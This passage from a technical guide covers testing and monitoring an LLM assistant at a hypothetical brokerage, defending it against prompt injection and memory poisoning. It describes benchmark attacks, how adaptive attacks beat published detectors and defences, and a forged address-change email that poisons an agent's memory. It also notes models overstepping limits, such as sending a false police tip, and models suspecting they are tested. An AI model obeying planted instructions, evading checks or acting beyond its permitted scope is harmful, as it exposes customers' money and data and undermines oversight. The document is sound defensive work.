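Sasidharan and colleagues describe no screening of what callers or the model say. Screening would be hard to add to this design because a pattern check needs text, and the gateway passes the audio on before it is transcribed. Delaying speech long enough to check it would also disrupt the conversation. At two digits a second, a caller takes 7.5 seconds to read out the first 15 digits of a card number, a hundred times the delay for streamed text. Replies are easier to screen when the model writes text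 and a second program speaks it, because the software can check the text before anyone hears it.

A 30-minute call would also need several tokens, because the brokerage's tokens last ten minutes. If the brokerage adds voice, callers should enter card numbers on the keypad, and the phone system should remove the tones before the audio reaches the model. Orders should still go to the confirmation screen, because a caller who hears "sell 200 shares at 405p" mid-conversation can easily say yes to the wrong number.

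## Testing whether the requirements hold

The confirmation screen protects customers only if the order system rejects every order that lacks a confirmation. The brokerage's developers intended it to, but Microsoft's developers also intended Copilot to skip confidential emails in the Sent Items folder, and it didn't. Before the assistant goes live, somebody has to test each requirement by trying to make it fail.

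### The order of testing

The brokerage should begin with the tests that need the fewest resources and give the same result every time, because the faults they detect can make later results meaningless.

The easiest tests to run don't involve a model. A script sends the account service requests it should refuse, such as one with an expired token or one that pairs a customer's token with another customer's account number. Testers can also put a confidential message in every mail folder and check that the employees' search never returns it. This check would probably have caught Copilot's fault. These tests can't detect a data flow the brokerage left off its drawing, or a rule that works as written but is wrong.

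Next, testers give the assistant ordinary tasks with no attack present. This shows whether it is useful and catches mistakes, such as a misquoted price or an action nobody requested. These tests must come before any attack, because an assistant that can't complete its users' tasks probably can't complete an attacker's either, and so looks secure.

The testers then plant known attacks in every field a stranger could write to, including payment references and error messages. They can easily rerun this test after each change and compare the results, but it only measures resistance to known attacks.

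In an adaptive attack, people and programs that know how the defences work try to get past them, and change their approach after each failure. This test is harder to arrange, but it gives the best evidence of whether the defences would stop a determined attacker. If the testers don't get in, though, they may have lacked skill or time.

Finally, the brokerage tests the whole system with a different canary secret in every store, including the caches and logs. Testers repeat the ordinary tasks and the attacks, then search every output channel for the secrets. If one turns up in a search query, they know which store it came from, and they may discover an unlisted channel. The search misses paraphrased secrets. The stores should contain only invented customers, since the user images that OpenAI's agents posted online came from data OpenAI had made available for training and evaluation.

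### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark used for many of the published results on defences, covers the middle of this sequence. It simulates four workplaces: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has tools, made-up data, user tasks such as paying a bill stored in a file, and attacker's goals such as sending money to the attacker's account. Each also has marked places where a stranger's text could plausibly appear.

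The benchmark pairs every user task in a workplace with every attacker goal in that workplace. The four workplaces have 97 tasks and 27 goals in total, which gives 629 test cases.

After each run, ordinary code checks what changed in the simulated workplace, for example whether money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model to judge the results, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

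The benchmark reports three scores:

- the share of user tasks completed when there is no attack;
- the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task despite an attack, with no harmful side effects;
- the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

An agent that refuses every request gets a perfect last score and zero on the other two. The middle score also reveals attacks that only stop the agent from working, which a count of stolen data would miss.

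In 2024, every model completed less than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks when not under attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, and adding a detector cut the success rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried to. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent can't complete that request, its failure to do so under attack is not evidence of security.

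### Why the benchmark has aged

Debenedetti and colleagues meant researchers to extend AgentDojo with new attacks designed against each new defence, but developers have often reported results against the attacks that came with it. Those attacks have been public since 2024, so a developer can easily tune a defence to stop them.

The tasks are also dated, because too few depend on fetched data. Wang and colleagues therefore built AgentPI, a benchmark with five kinds of task in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. *StepGuard* (2026) describes another successor, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. Some of the outside text in AgentDyn contains instructions the agent must follow, so a defence that discards every instruction it finds will prevent the agent from completing the user's task.

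AgentDojo is still widely used. It now has more than 900 pairings, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four workplaces. The brokerage could use it to screen candidate models, but the 16 banking tasks are too few to represent its business. It would learn more by copying AgentDojo's structure and writing a few hundred tasks from real customers' questions, including many like "sell if the quarterly report shows a loss".

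### From 11% to 81%

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes an exercise that showed how much a test result can depend on the attacks used. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

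CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks. They measured the results on tasks they had held back, so the attacks could not be fitted to the test. The best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about a firm's system.

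CAISI also found that an average success rate can hide the serious cases. The average across five attacker goals was 57%, but the goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Downloading and running a malicious program was highly damaging and also had a high success rate. The brokerage should report a separate rate for each consequence, because an attack that reveals a customer's holdings is much worse than one that changes the tone of a reply.

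### Twelve defences, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) went beyond one model and one benchmark, testing twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Two mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the rest largely address prompt injection.

The researchers used largely established methods. Their programs proposed attack texts, scored the results and used the most promising texts to write the next batch. They adjusted this loop to suit each defence. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences by hand.

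Adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting, which marks text by its origin, had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's own attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four detectors missed over 90% of attacks, and the fourth missed 71%. MELON reruns the agent without the user's request and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. Attacks got past it 76% of the time when the attacking program had no information about the method, and 95% when it did.

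Defenders can reasonably object to some of the test conditions. The attacking programs had plenty of computing power and could see each detector's confidence score, which nobody emailing the brokerage would receive. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. They accept that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attackers, and Google's survey of the web suggests that many exist. But the people in the competition succeeded in every scenario the researchers evaluated, despite having only limited information and feedback.

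A stronger objection is that all twelve defences rely on a model's judgement. Unlike CaMeL, none uses ordinary software to enforce rules on what the agent may do, so the results don't show that such designs fail. CaMeL's low attack success rates in *AutoDojo* are encouraging, although the automated attacks there may have been weaker.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust. When attacks fail, the result is only as reliable as the effort behind them, so a vendor who reports that no attack succeeded should also say who attacked, what they knew and how long they tried.

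### People and programs

In 2025, people were still better attackers than the search program. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, the program succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a later competition hosted by the security firm Gray Swan. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable ones weren't consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. When the brokerage compares models, it can therefore develop its attacks against the most resistant candidate and then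 try them on the others.

Attack programs have since improved a great deal. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find attacks and tried it against GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of the competition's test. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. OpenAI was testing its own attacker on its own model, so an outsider might do less well. Still, a test by a few people over a few days no longer represents the best available attack, so the brokerage should use both human testers and programs.

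### Figures for current models

Developers publish their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table below gives some recent figures for attacks hidden in data that an agent reads, and one from November 2025 for comparison.

| Model | Conditions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, November 2025: 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
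| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 2026: 1 and 15 attempts | 0.2% and 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same comparison, published by Anthropic: 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests: share of attempts | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, extra safeguards off | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, extra safeguards on: 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding agent, adaptive attack: 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |

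The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the 2026 Gray Swan results, from 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the browser tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's tests, and Digital Applied (2026) gives the coding figure.

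Models have clearly become harder to hijack, but the figures in the table's last column can't be ranked against each other because they don't all measure the same thing. GPT-5.6 Sol appears at both 20.0% and 3.77%, and both could be right, because one counts scenarios broken within 15 attempts and the other counts single attempts on different material. Fable 5's 0.41% is an excellent result if it is the share of scenarios that attackers broke, but if it is the share of attempts that succeeded, 200 independent attempts on each scenario would break 56% of them.

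Even two models from one developer can rank differently on different tests. Opus 5 did better than the smaller Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark (2.0% against 5.9% after 15 attempts) but worse in the browser without extra safeguards (3.7% against 0.93%). A brokerage whose assistant reads emails and news should test candidate models on emails and news, and give little weight to coding results.

The 0% result depends on two safeguards around the model. One scans incoming data for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions before they run. A firm that uses Opus 5 through an API and builds its own agent can't assume it gets the same protection, so it should test the setup it will use.

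Models can also suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. The brokerage can reduce the problem by building its test cases from realistic messages, with plausible names and untidy threads. The problem doesn't affect tests of the order system, which contains no model.

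### What a clean result shows

If the brokerage plants 300 attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. If each attack has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attacks are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a clean result would have been unlikely if the true rate were higher. Statisticians call this 1% the 95% upper bound. For n clean tests, the bound is approximately 3 ÷ n, which gives 2.3% for the 129 browser scenarios.

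If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An assistant that passed all 300 tests could therefore still be more likely than not to fail at least once against 100 such attempts.

To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 1%, the brokerage would need to hold the success rate to about 0.01% per attempt. Showing this would take about 30,000 independent tests with no successes.

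The formula holds only if the test cases are independent, which they seldom are. AgentDojo's 629 cases combine only 97 tasks with 27 attacker goals. If an agent passed all of them, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.5% on its failure rate. But if the result depends mostly on the attacker's goal, the agent has in effect passed 27 tests, and the bound is over 10%. Running the same 30 cases ten times each doesn't produce 300 independent tests either.

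### Attackers don't choose at random

The calculation also assumes that real attacks resemble the ones in the test and that each new attempt is drawn independently from the same pool. Neither assumption holds, so the result can be too high or too low.

Repeating old attacks works less well than it would if each attempt were independent. At a 4.7% chance per attempt, independent attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 would have succeeded at least once within ten attempts 38% of the time, and within 100 attempts 99% of the time. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. When CAISI tried each of its attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts with a 57% chance would almost always have succeeded at least once. Some scenarios are harder than others, and an attack that has failed 20 times in a hard one will probably fail again.

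An attacker who learns succeeds much more often than the formula predicts. The attacks that raised CAISI's success rate from 11% to 81% targeted one model's weaknesses, and however many times the model had resisted the older attacks, that would not have shown it could resist these. Once somebody publishes an attack that works on the brokerage's model, anyone can copy it, and the success rate may rise from 0.1% to 80% within a day.

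For this reason, the brokerage shouldn't make "fewer than 1% of attacks succeed" its condition for letting the assistant place orders. The figure is useful for choosing between models and for noticing when an update has made attacks more likely to succeed. Whether the assistant is safe to release depends more on what happens after an attack succeeds.

Testers should record two results for each attack: whether it misled the model, and whether anything forbidden then happened outside the model. Suppose they attack a brokerage's assistant 500 times and get it to prepare 40 orders that the customer didn't ask for, but the order system refuses to execute any of them without confirmation. The 40 orders are still a defect, and the brokerage should reduce their number because customers may confirm one by mistake. An order executed without confirmation would stop the release, even if it took a million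 attempts to produce one.

### Acceptance criteria

Some of the brokerage's requirements cover few enough cases that testers can check them all. Suppose the assistant has nine tools, four kinds of session (such as a logged-in chat or an email) and five token states (such as valid, expired or missing). That makes 180 combinations, and a script can try them all in minutes. The order system might have six states and accept seven kinds of message, which adds another 42 combinations.

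An exhaustive check covers only the items on its list, so it will miss a tool that somebody forgot to include. Trying messages one at a time also won't show what happens when two arrive together. To test that, testers should deliberately change the data at the worst moment, just before the system writes it, as Zheng and colleagues did. Where a rule is small and critical, developers can also prove that the code follows it. A proof covers every input, but it relies on the rule being stated correctly.

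Testing can only estimate the accuracy of replies. The brokerage requires at least 99% of replies about prices, holdings and orders to be correct, and its weekly check allows at most five errors in 500. This check works as an alarm but is too lenient for approving a release, because an assistant that makes five errors in 500 could have a true error rate of up to 2.1%, using the same 95% standard as before. To show that the rate is below 1%, the assistant could make at most one error in 500.

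That limit would reject many good assistants. One with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass only 29% of the time. If the brokerage samples 2,000 replies, it can allow 12 errors and still show that the rate is below 1%. The same assistant would then pass 79% of the time. The larger sample takes more work to check, but code can compare most of the figures with the source records.

| Requirement | Test | Condition for release | Kind of evidence |
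|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer sees only their own records | All 180 combinations of tool, session and token | No wrong answer | Exhaustive for the listed cases |
| No order without confirmation | All 42 combinations of state and message, then forced changes at the worst moment | No unconfirmed order | Exhaustive, plus targeted tests |
| No price more than 15 seconds old | Stalled, late, repeated and misnumbered messages | No stale price passes | Targeted tests of ordinary software |
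| Correct replies | 2,000 replies compared with source records | At most 12 errors | Estimate |
| Useful without an attack | 400 ordinary tasks, a quarter of which depend on fetched data | At least 360 completed, and at least 80 of those 100 | Estimate |
| Known attacks | 300 planted instructions in every kind of stranger's text | Nothing forbidden happens; the model obeys at most three | Estimate, for old attacks only |
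| Adaptive attack | 20 days of expert work and an automated attacker, both with full knowledge of the design | Nothing forbidden happens | Failure to break, with the effort stated |
| No leaks | Canary secrets in every store during all of the above | No secret in any channel where it isn't allowed | Failure to detect |

The row on known attacks allows the model three mistakes but no forbidden consequences. The limit on mistakes is a quality target, which the brokerage can adjust as models change. It should fix the other limits before testing starts, because a team that has seen four errors where three are allowed can usually find a reason not to count one.

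Code should check executed orders, sent messages and database records for the consequences of each attack. Nasr and colleagues warn that the kind of text that fools a model can also fool a model used to judge it, so the researchers checked every successful attack by hand. The brokerage can do the same for the successful attacks in its own tests, and for a sample of those that code recorded as failures.

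### Who should test

The assistant's developers are well placed to attack it because they know its weak points, but they also have a deadline and an interest in seeing it pass. The brokerage should therefore hire outside testers for the adaptive attack and give them the design documents. The testers have only 20 days, while an attacker may have months to work out the design, so a test without the documents wouldn't show what such an attacker could do.

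Outside testing of a model is limited evidence that a system using it meets its security requirements. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. But the blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, which measures what AI models can do, received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. An outside report covers only the version tested and the risks the testers looked for. None of these organisations tested whether a brokerage's order system refuses an unconfirmed order.

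Independence can also be partial. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper on Gray Swan's competition with two governments' institutes. This gave the researchers access and expertise, and all 13 models still proved vulnerable. A buyer should be more careful when a developer publishes a comparison with its rivals, and should ask whether the testers put equal effort into each model.

### Testing again after a change

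Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September, and called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the outside injection benchmark. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two more models on 9 November. A brokerage that changed models at each release would have switched three times in four months, and each switch could have invalidated its test results. The changes in the browser and Gray Swan figures show why it can't assume that a newer or larger model is safer for its own use.

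The model can also change without the brokerage choosing a new one. When Fable 5.2's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic has an older model answer instead. A news article about a computer virus might trigger the switch, even though few brokerage customers ask about either subject. The brokerage should find out which models may answer and test each one, or have its software reject answers from any model the brokerage hasn't approved.

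The access tests and the planted attacks take little effort, so the brokerage can run them automatically after every change to the model, the system prompt, a tool or a safeguard. For a new model, the developers also need to repeat the ordinary tasks, the sample of 2,000 replies and the canary test, and to run a new adaptive attack, perhaps for five days instead of 20. If only the wording of the system prompt has changed, they can leave out the adaptive attack, since the order system and the account service have not changed.

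The brokerage should add every successful attack to the planted set, so that testers notice if an old weakness returns. This set gradually becomes less informative as developers tune the assistant to pass it. The brokerage should also keep a second set that the developers never see, and replace part of it each quarter with new attacks that outside testers have found. If the assistant does much better on the first set than on the second, the developers have been tuning it to the first set.

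Passing all of these tests doesn't show how the assistant will behave with messages that nobody thought to include. OpenAI made a similar point about its alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. When it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, it added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

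## Keeping the intended behaviour after release

An assistant that passes every test in March may behave differently in June, even if the brokerage has not changed it. This can happen because customers start asking about new subjects, publishers redesign their pages, the assistant's memory fills up, or the provider replaces the model. The brokerage can recognise a change for the worse only if it has written down how the assistant should behave.

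### Writing down the intended behaviour

Two reviewers could disagree about whether a reply complies with a requirement such as "The assistant shall be helpful, careful and professional." The brokerage therefore writes statements about permitted actions, refusals, accuracy and tone, and gives each one a way to count violations. The figures are again invented.

| Kind | Statement | How to count | Limit |
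|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | In an email session, the assistant requests only the document search and the reply draft. | Software counts requests for other tools | 1 in 1,000 sessions |
| Refusals | Asked which share to buy, the assistant declines and offers the firm's published research. | 200 test questions | At least 196 correct |
| Answers it should not refuse | Asked how a share or a fund works, the assistant explains. | 200 test questions | At most 10 refusals |
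| Accuracy | Prices, holdings and order status match the source records. | Weekly check of 500 replies | At most 5 errors |
| Tone | The assistant never urges a customer to hurry and never jokes about a loss. | Two employees separately grade 100 replies a week | At most 2 that either employee marks |

Software already blocks the tools that an email session may not use, so a request for one does no harm. But a rise in such requests is an early sign of trouble. Refusals need two rows because an assistant that refuses everything would pass the first. Tone is the hardest to measure. If the two employees often disagree about the same reply, the brokerage should rewrite the statement before it blames the assistant.

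The first row lists what the assistant may do, which is safer than listing what it may not do. Nobody can think of every bad action in advance, and a list of permitted actions excludes the forgotten ones by default. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules, which are still worth having for the worst actions.

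### Four causes of a change

If the weekly check shows more violations than usual, the cause could be a poisoned memory, a shift in the incoming data, an update to the model or the prompt, or further training on live data.

| Cause | What the logs show | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | Bad answers cluster in sessions that loaded the same stored entry | Rules on what the assistant may save, and for how long |
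| Shift in incoming data | Bad answers follow one source or topic, across many customers | Reference questions on a schedule |
| Update to the model or prompt | Several topics change at once, usually when a new version starts | Fixed versions, and a trial beside the old one |
| Further training on live data | A step at each new set of weights, often too small to notice | Review of the data before any training |

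To tell these causes apart, the brokerage keeps 200 reference questions with known answers and a stored copy of the data each one needs. It runs them every night with an empty memory. If they start to fail, the cause is the model, the prompt or the training, since the data and the memory have not changed. If they still pass, an engineer repeats a customer's failed question without that customer's stored notes. A correct answer suggests that the notes caused the failure. If the answer is still wrong, the engineer replaces today's pages with last week's to see whether the incoming data is responsible.

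A model's answers vary from run to run, so a single failure is weak evidence that its behaviour has changed. If each question has a 1% chance of failing on any night, an average of two of the 200 will fail each night. The chance that a given question fails both that night and the next is 0.01², or one in 10,000, so 200 questions would produce a false alarm about once every 50 nights. The brokerage therefore sends an alert only when the same question fails two nights in a row.

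### Poisoned memory

An attack through the assistant's memory works only if the assistant saves a false entry, loads it in a later conversation and acts on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each step. The researchers made 700 combinations by pairing documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with false memories about the user. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the false memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the false memory in only 15 of the 200 combinations meant to influence an agent's actions.

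In tests of the whole sequence, with a separate program managing the memory, the later conversation went the attacker's way in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases that concerned the assistant's behaviour. (The paper also gives a range of 60% to 89%, but its abstract and its introduction attach that range to different steps, so the figures for the whole sequence are safer to quote.)

The brokerage's inbox is closer to the set-up in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), where an office assistant reads incoming mail automatically and the attacker can only send an email. In one example, the attacker writes that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, the agents saved the false content about 98% of the time, and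 it took effect later about 60% of the time.

A changed address, like the false passages planted in document stores, need not contain a command that a filter could detect. This fits the finding in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

Some of the older figures need more caution. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier attack, with a reported injection success rate of over 95%, had mostly been tested under idealised or controlled conditions. Torres and colleagues similarly criticise studies that gave the attacker direct access to the agent or its memory. However, their own agents tended to save every interaction, which a brokerage's agent doesn't have to do.

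An assistant with a vulnerable memory can still do well on ordinary tests. The ten agents in *MemPoison* (2026) completed 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly when nobody had tampered with their memory. With a poisoned entry present, 55% to 67% of their responses moved towards the attacker's target. Sanitising the memory cut this to 27% overall, but the rate ranged from 8% at the first of three difficulty levels to 37% at the third.

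### What the assistant may remember

*MemPoison* also found that entries from tool replies and from other agents did more damage than those from the user's own input. The brokerage's first rule is therefore that the assistant may save only what a logged-in customer types, and nothing from an email, a web page or a tool reply.

The second rule restricts the memory to a form with fields for the customer's language, preferred name, preferred length of reply, and up to 20 companies to follow, chosen from a fixed list. The form has no field for an address, a bank account or a standing instruction. Each entry expires after 90 days unless the customer renews it, and customers can see and delete their own entries. If a false entry does get in, the worst result is probably that the customer receives some unwanted news about a company.

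These rules make the assistant less useful. Customers will notice, for example, that it can't remember they are saving for a house. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes this tension as inherent, because saving and retrieving information freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities to attack.

An assistant that needs free-text notes can use a defence like the one Torres and colleagues propose. It combines a policy on what to save, at one of three levels of strictness, with an optional screen that removes suspicious entries before the model reads them. In their tests, this greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss of usefulness. Pulipaka and colleagues found the defences they tried less encouraging. Some reduced false entries but worked unevenly across models and against adaptive attacks.

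Labels can help when screening fails, since a note that keeps its untrusted label can't later authorise a payment. Labels also don't make notes much harder to find. In the experiment by Girrens and Wang, later requests retrieved the stored result they needed in 89.9% of cases with the label rules on and 95.4% with them off. The bigger problem was that the rules blocked legitimate uses of what the agent had found.

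The software around the memory store has to enforce any rules. Some products use a separate program that reads each conversation afterwards and decides what to keep. Pulipaka and colleagues note that the harmful content is already in the conversation when this program runs, so a check on the assistant's replies comes too late.

### When the incoming data shifts

The assistant can also get worse when its model, prompt and memory are all sound. If a publisher moves the numbers in its results pages from the text into an image, the retrieval service will pass on the pages without the numbers, and the assistant may use old numbers instead. This can happen without an attack, even though every page still comes from an approved source.

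The logs should therefore include the average length of pages from each publisher, the share of items in quarantine, and the share of searches that return nothing. In this example, the average length of one publisher's pages would fall overnight while the others stayed the same.

The brokerage also runs part of its reference set twice, once with the stored data and once with live data. If only the live run fails, the new data probably caused the failure. This works only for questions whose answers stay the same, such as a company's profit for 2024. The software has to check answers that change, such as today's share price, against the source record.

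Customers' questions also change. When a new tax year begins, many customers ask about allowances that the reference set doesn't mention, so the nightly run keeps passing without testing answers about them. Every quarter, the brokerage should compare the topics of real questions with those in the set and add any that are missing.

### A new model behind the same prompt

A firm that rents a model usually can't keep it for long. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of release and don't always announce the changes they make before then. The paper describes a prompt as a behavioural specification that a new model may interpret differently, for example by following some instructions more strictly. It recommends treating a change of model as a new release and retesting every prompt in the chain. At the brokerage, these include the prompt that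 extracts figures from quarterly reports.

A change can raise the average score and still be unsafe. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared versions of commercial models in nine combinations of version change and benchmark, and separated reliable changes from random variation. Every combination contained both improvements and losses. Even where the average rose, models did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the test items. At that rate, a model could do worse on about 17 of the brokerage's 200 reference questions while its overall score improved, and all 17 might concern share splits.

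If the new model were less confident on the questions it had become worse at, software could send those questions to the old model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a signal that would identify such questions across six benchmarks and found none that worked on all of them. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between the two versions worked best on harder mathematics and code. The brokerage therefore has to look at individual answers.

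An update can also change a model's output format. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which some Claude versions added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, and one wrapped its output in extra data. A person would hardly notice, but the brokerage's order tool accepts only one format and would reject the call. A jump in rejected calls just after an update is a useful sign of this fault.

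In the same trial, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider had changed its infrastructure without announcing it. The failure could also be ordinary variation between runs, and the trial was too small to tell which. The nightly reference questions can settle such cases, because a real change would keep causing failures.

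The brokerage uses a fixed version for as long as the provider offers it. Before switching, it runs the new version beside the old one for two weeks. Software sends both versions copies of the same requests, customers see only the old version's replies, and the new version can't place orders or write to memory. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, the new version corrects 18 of the old one's errors and makes 12 new ones. The average has improved by 0.6 percentage points. An employee should still read all 12 new errors and rerun them, since a few may be chance and the rest may have something in common. (The trial also doubles the number of prompts that reach a provider, so it shouldn't run longer than necessary.)

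If prompts need rewriting, *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a procedure used by a company called Tursio. Engineers run a fixed set of tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until all the tests pass. They then run the application's current workload and add any new failures to the test set. Tursio's first change of model took a couple of months, and this procedure reduced the work to a couple of weeks. The brokerage should start well before the date the provider retires the old model.

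Any model that helps with the monitoring needs the same care. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that grade search results and found that new versions lost some of their predecessors' abilities. The loss was 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash with one grading prompt, but a prompt that took the model through a multi-step rubric produced much higher losses in nearly all model families. If the brokerage has a model grade the tone of replies, an update to the grader can look like a change in the assistant, so the brokerage should never change both in the same week.

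### Learning from users

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Users set out to make it offensive. Within a day, it was posting racist messages and Microsoft had taken it offline. Tay repeated some of the worst messages because users asked it to, and Microsoft published little about how much it had actually learned, so the case is weaker evidence about training than people often suppose. It does show how quickly a group of users can discover that a system adopts what they tell it.

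Tay's failure was obvious to anyone who read its posts, but a failure in a model that trains every quarter on customers' conversations may be harder to notice. Suppose each of four training runs lowers the model's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, from 99.6% to 98.4% overall. Each drop is small enough to be mistaken for random variation, but together they take the assistant below its 99% requirement. The brokerage should therefore compare each new set of weights with the first release as well as with the previous one.

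Training on live data should also wait for a review. The brokerage would quarantine conversations for at least a month so that it has time to discover any attack. It would also apply its limit on documents per customer. A named employee would read a sample from each source and approve the final set. Even a careful reader can miss a well-made poisoned example, so the trained model would have to pass the same trial as any other new version.

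### How many cases it takes to see a change

Suppose 1% of replies violate one of the behaviour statements, and after an update the rate rises to 3%. The brokerage compares equal samples from before and after. It wants to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed, counting both rises and falls, and to detect a real rise of this size 80% of the time. Each sample then needs about

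n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

replies, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 0.01 and 0.03, this gives 7.84 × 0.039 ÷ 0.0004, or about 764. A slightly more exact formula gives 768, so the brokerage needs about 770 cases in each period.

At 500 checked replies a week, reaching 770 cases takes about a week and a half after the update. A small firm whose assistant has 20 conversations a day would need 39 days, even if it checked every one. A fault that began on 1 June might not show until 9 July, after about 23 violations. A busy firm that checked all of its 10,000 daily replies would reach 770 cases in under two hours, with about as many violations.

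Rather than wait, a small firm with 20 conversations a day can have an employee read them all. It can also compare one new sample with its past record. If thousands of past cases show that the old violation rate was 1%, then 500 new cases, or 25 days of conversations, are enough to detect a rise to 3%. Ten or more violations in those 500 cases would occur about 3% of the time if the rate were still 1%, and 93% of the time if it had risen to 3%. Detecting a larger rise, from 1% to 10%, takes only about 100 cases in each period.

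The nightly reference questions don't depend on traffic, so they are more valuable to a small firm than to a large one. A firm also doesn't need statistics to identify some faults. A single order executed without a confirmation is a fault on the day it happens, however few customers the firm has.

The brokerage's weekly limit of five errors in 500 works differently from this test. An assistant with a true error rate of exactly 1% would exceed the limit in 38% of weeks. Exceeding the limit is therefore an acceptable reason for somebody to look at the errors, but a poor reason to shut the assistant down.

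### What to log, and how long to keep it

To trace a bad answer to its cause, an investigator needs a log of the time, the customer, the model and prompt versions, and the items in the context window with their labels. The log should also include every tool call, including refused ones, every memory read or write, and every human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add changes to identities and permissions to this list. They also warn that agents produce long, repetitive records in which useful signs are hard to find. Someone has to look for those signs, although ETSI only recommends analysing the logs.

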